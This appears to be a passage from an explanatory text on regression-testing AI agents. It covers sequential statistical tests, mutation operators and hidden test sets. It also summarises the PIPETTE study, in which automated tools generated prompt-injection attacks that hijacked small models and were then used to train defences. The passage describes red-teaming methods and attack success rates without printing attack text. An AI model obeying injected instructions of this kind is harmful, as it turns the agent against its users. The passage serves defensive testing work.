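A regression test checks whether a change has made something worse. An agent's results vary from run to run anyway, so the team needs a rule for telling a real decline from bad luck. Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, applies its pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts to the comparison of an old version with a new one:

- **Fail:** the new version's success rate is significantly lower, and the drop is at least as large as the smallest one the team cares about.
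- **Pass:** there is no significant drop, and the test had enough runs to detect one of that size.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

Requiring enough runs prevents a team from passing a new version just because ten trials found nothing significant. In AgentAssay, a fail blocks the new version, an inconclusive result goes to a person, and a pass releases the version if the tests covered enough of the workflow.

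Such tests are expensive. By Bhardwaj's formula, each version needs about 215 runs to give a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%. To save runs, AgentAssay can use Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares one version with a fixed standard and stops as soon as the evidence is clear.

Suppose the company wants a reviewer agent that catches 90% of planted failures and would consider 80% unacceptable. The tester keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are from an 80% reviewer to how likely they are from a 90% one. The ratio starts at 1. Each catch multiplies it by 8/9, and each miss doubles it because an 80% reviewer misses twice as often, so about six catches offset one miss. If the company accepts a 5% risk of failing a good reviewer and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, the reviewer passes when the ratio falls to 0.105 and fails when it reaches 18. Twenty catches in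 a row are enough to pass, and five misses in a row are enough to fail. The tester can check the ratio after every trial because these limits already account for repeated checking.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs, while a fixed test used 100. This is close to the best case because the agents succeeded in every run, so the test always stopped after 22 straight successes. For an agent whose true success rate is exactly 90%, he calculates that the sequential test would need about 52 runs on average, compared with 109 for a fixed test.

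Bhardwaj also never made an agent worse on purpose (he says such experiments are in preparation), so his experiments don't show whether AgentAssay would catch a real decline. His second method compares patterns of behaviour, such as which tools an agent uses and how long its answers are. It detected changes with 86% power, but without a planted decline nobody can tell whether those changes mattered. He also claims a 100% saving from reusing records of old runs. As he points out, old records can't show how a new version behaves, so a team that has just changed its reviewer agent still has to run it.

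AgentAssay's mutation operators, its 12 standard ways of altering an agent, are useful for a different purpose. They fall into four groups:

- **Instructions:** replace a word with a synonym, change the order, add irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
- **Tools:** remove one, change the order in which they are listed or make a description misleading.
- **Model:** swap it for a similar one or for a weaker one.
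- **Context:** cut the input short, add irrelevant documents or shuffle them.

A company can apply these changes to its reviewer agent to find out whether its planted failures would reveal that the gate had become worse. If someone deletes the instruction about duplicates and the detection rate stays the same, either the reviewer doesn't need the instruction or the test set has too few duplicates. Replacing a word with a synonym should make no difference. If it does, the reviewer's verdicts depend on incidental choices of wording.

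### Turning red-team findings into tests

Red-teamers often report a weakness and move on, and nobody checks whether it comes back in the next version. Bousetouane proposes that experts turn each finding into a reusable scenario, which he calls a trap, with rules for what counts as a failure and what evidence proves it. Software then runs all the traps on every new version, and the experts add more when regulations change or something goes wrong in use.

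For a review gate, the team would store the bad work that got through, the evidence the gate had, the correct verdict and a corrected copy as a control case. A rule that software can check against the record is best. For example, in one of Bousetouane's tests, a financial adviser agent had to log every substantive discussion. 40 turns qualified, but the agent called the logging tool only 10 times.

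Scores from a model judge are less suitable for comparing versions. The median score in Bousetouane's tests was 7.76 out of 10 with the smallest judge and 6.27 with the largest, so changing the judge between versions could lower the scores even if performance hadn't declined. He hasn't compared the judges with human experts. He also hasn't run the tests without the traps, so it isn't clear how much the traps contribute.

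Whether the library is worth writing depends on how often the team will use it. Suppose the library costs £4,000 to write, an expert review of a run costs £50, and an automated run costs £5, with one automated run in ten needing a £50 follow-up. Each automated run then saves £40 on average, so the library pays for itself after 100 runs.

### How a catalogue ages

Reusing the same failures can inflate a gate's score. Suppose a gate catches 40 of the 50 failures in a catalogue, and the team writes a special rule for each of the ten it missed. The gate now scores 100%, but if the rules are narrow, it may still catch only 80% of failures outside the catalogue. Philipp gave the same warning about the verification farm's perfect score after its fixes. The catalogue also becomes outdated even when the gate stays the same, because a new worker makes new kinds of error.

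Adding more items doesn't necessarily help. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The researchers used two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful attacks on two small models. They then trained each model to resist one tool's collection and tested it on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack it hadn't seen. The table shows how many tasks the most successful kind of attack hijacked.

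| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (4,282 attacks) | 19 of 40 (7,132 attacks) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 of 40 (4,282 attacks) | 5 of 40 (7,132 attacks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (1,671 attacks) | 11 of 40 (1,783 attacks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 of 40 (1,671 attacks) | 8 of 40 (1,783 attacks) |

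The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but three of the four differences were only one or two tasks, and the two Llama collections were nearly the same size. Even the largest difference, 19 tasks against 11, could be chance, since an exact test that ignores the pairing of tasks gives a p-value of about 0.1. The rates are also high because the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected model, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains.

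He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept rewording a few techniques. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording and not by how the attack works. The researchers therefore built a third tool that is rewarded for using techniques it hasn't used before. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others, and gave the strongest defence in all four settings. So a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Variety plausibly explains the difference, but this isn't proven, because the collections also differed in other ways and nobody has checked the grading model's variety ratings against human judgment.

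The lesson applies best when a team uses planted failures to improve a gate, for instance as examples in a reviewer agent's instructions. It applies less well to measurement, where near-copies only make the detection rate look more precise than it is. A gap in coverage also matters less with a worker's honest errors, which fall into it only by chance, than with an attacker who searches for it.

Training Llama to imitate correct behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40% to 15%. A catalogue of failures alone would not reveal this drop, so a team should rerun the control cases each time it tunes its gate.

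### A public set, a hidden set and fresh cases

A company can slow the ageing by dividing its planted failures into three sets, each with its own control cases.

| Set | Who can see it | When to run it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regression set | Everyone who works on the gate | After every change | Checking that old faults haven't come back |
| Hidden set | Only the tester | Before a new model or a major change goes live, and a few times a year | Estimating the detection rate on failures nobody has tuned the gate to |
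| Fresh cases | The tester at first, then everyone | As incidents happen | Finding kinds of failure that the other sets lack |

The tester should divide one varied pool of failures at random into the public and hidden sets, so that the two sets are equally hard. If the gate later catches 49 of 50 public failures but only 38 of 50 hidden ones, the team has probably tuned it to the public set. All versions of the same failure should go into the same set, because a failure isn't hidden if the public set contains one that differs only in its region.

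Once the tester tells the developers which failures from the hidden set the gate missed, so that they can fix the gate, those failures belong in the public set and the tester needs new ones. The tester can make the hidden set last longer by telling the developers only the overall rates when the gate meets the required standard.

New cases come from errors that reached the sales director, near misses that someone caught by luck, and red-team findings. For each one, the tester rebuilds the faulty work in the isolated copy, confirms that the old gate approves it, and makes a corrected version as a control. After the team fixes the gate, the tester plants a few variants that the developers haven't seen, to check that the fix covers more than the original case. The original case then goes into the public set, and unused variants can go into the hidden set.

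The tester shouldn't calculate a detection rate from the incidents alone. Most of them are on record because the gate missed them, so even a good gate would score close to zero on them before any repairs. To keep the hidden set close to what the worker does now, the tester can check a random sample of recent drafts and add any errors, including those the gate caught.
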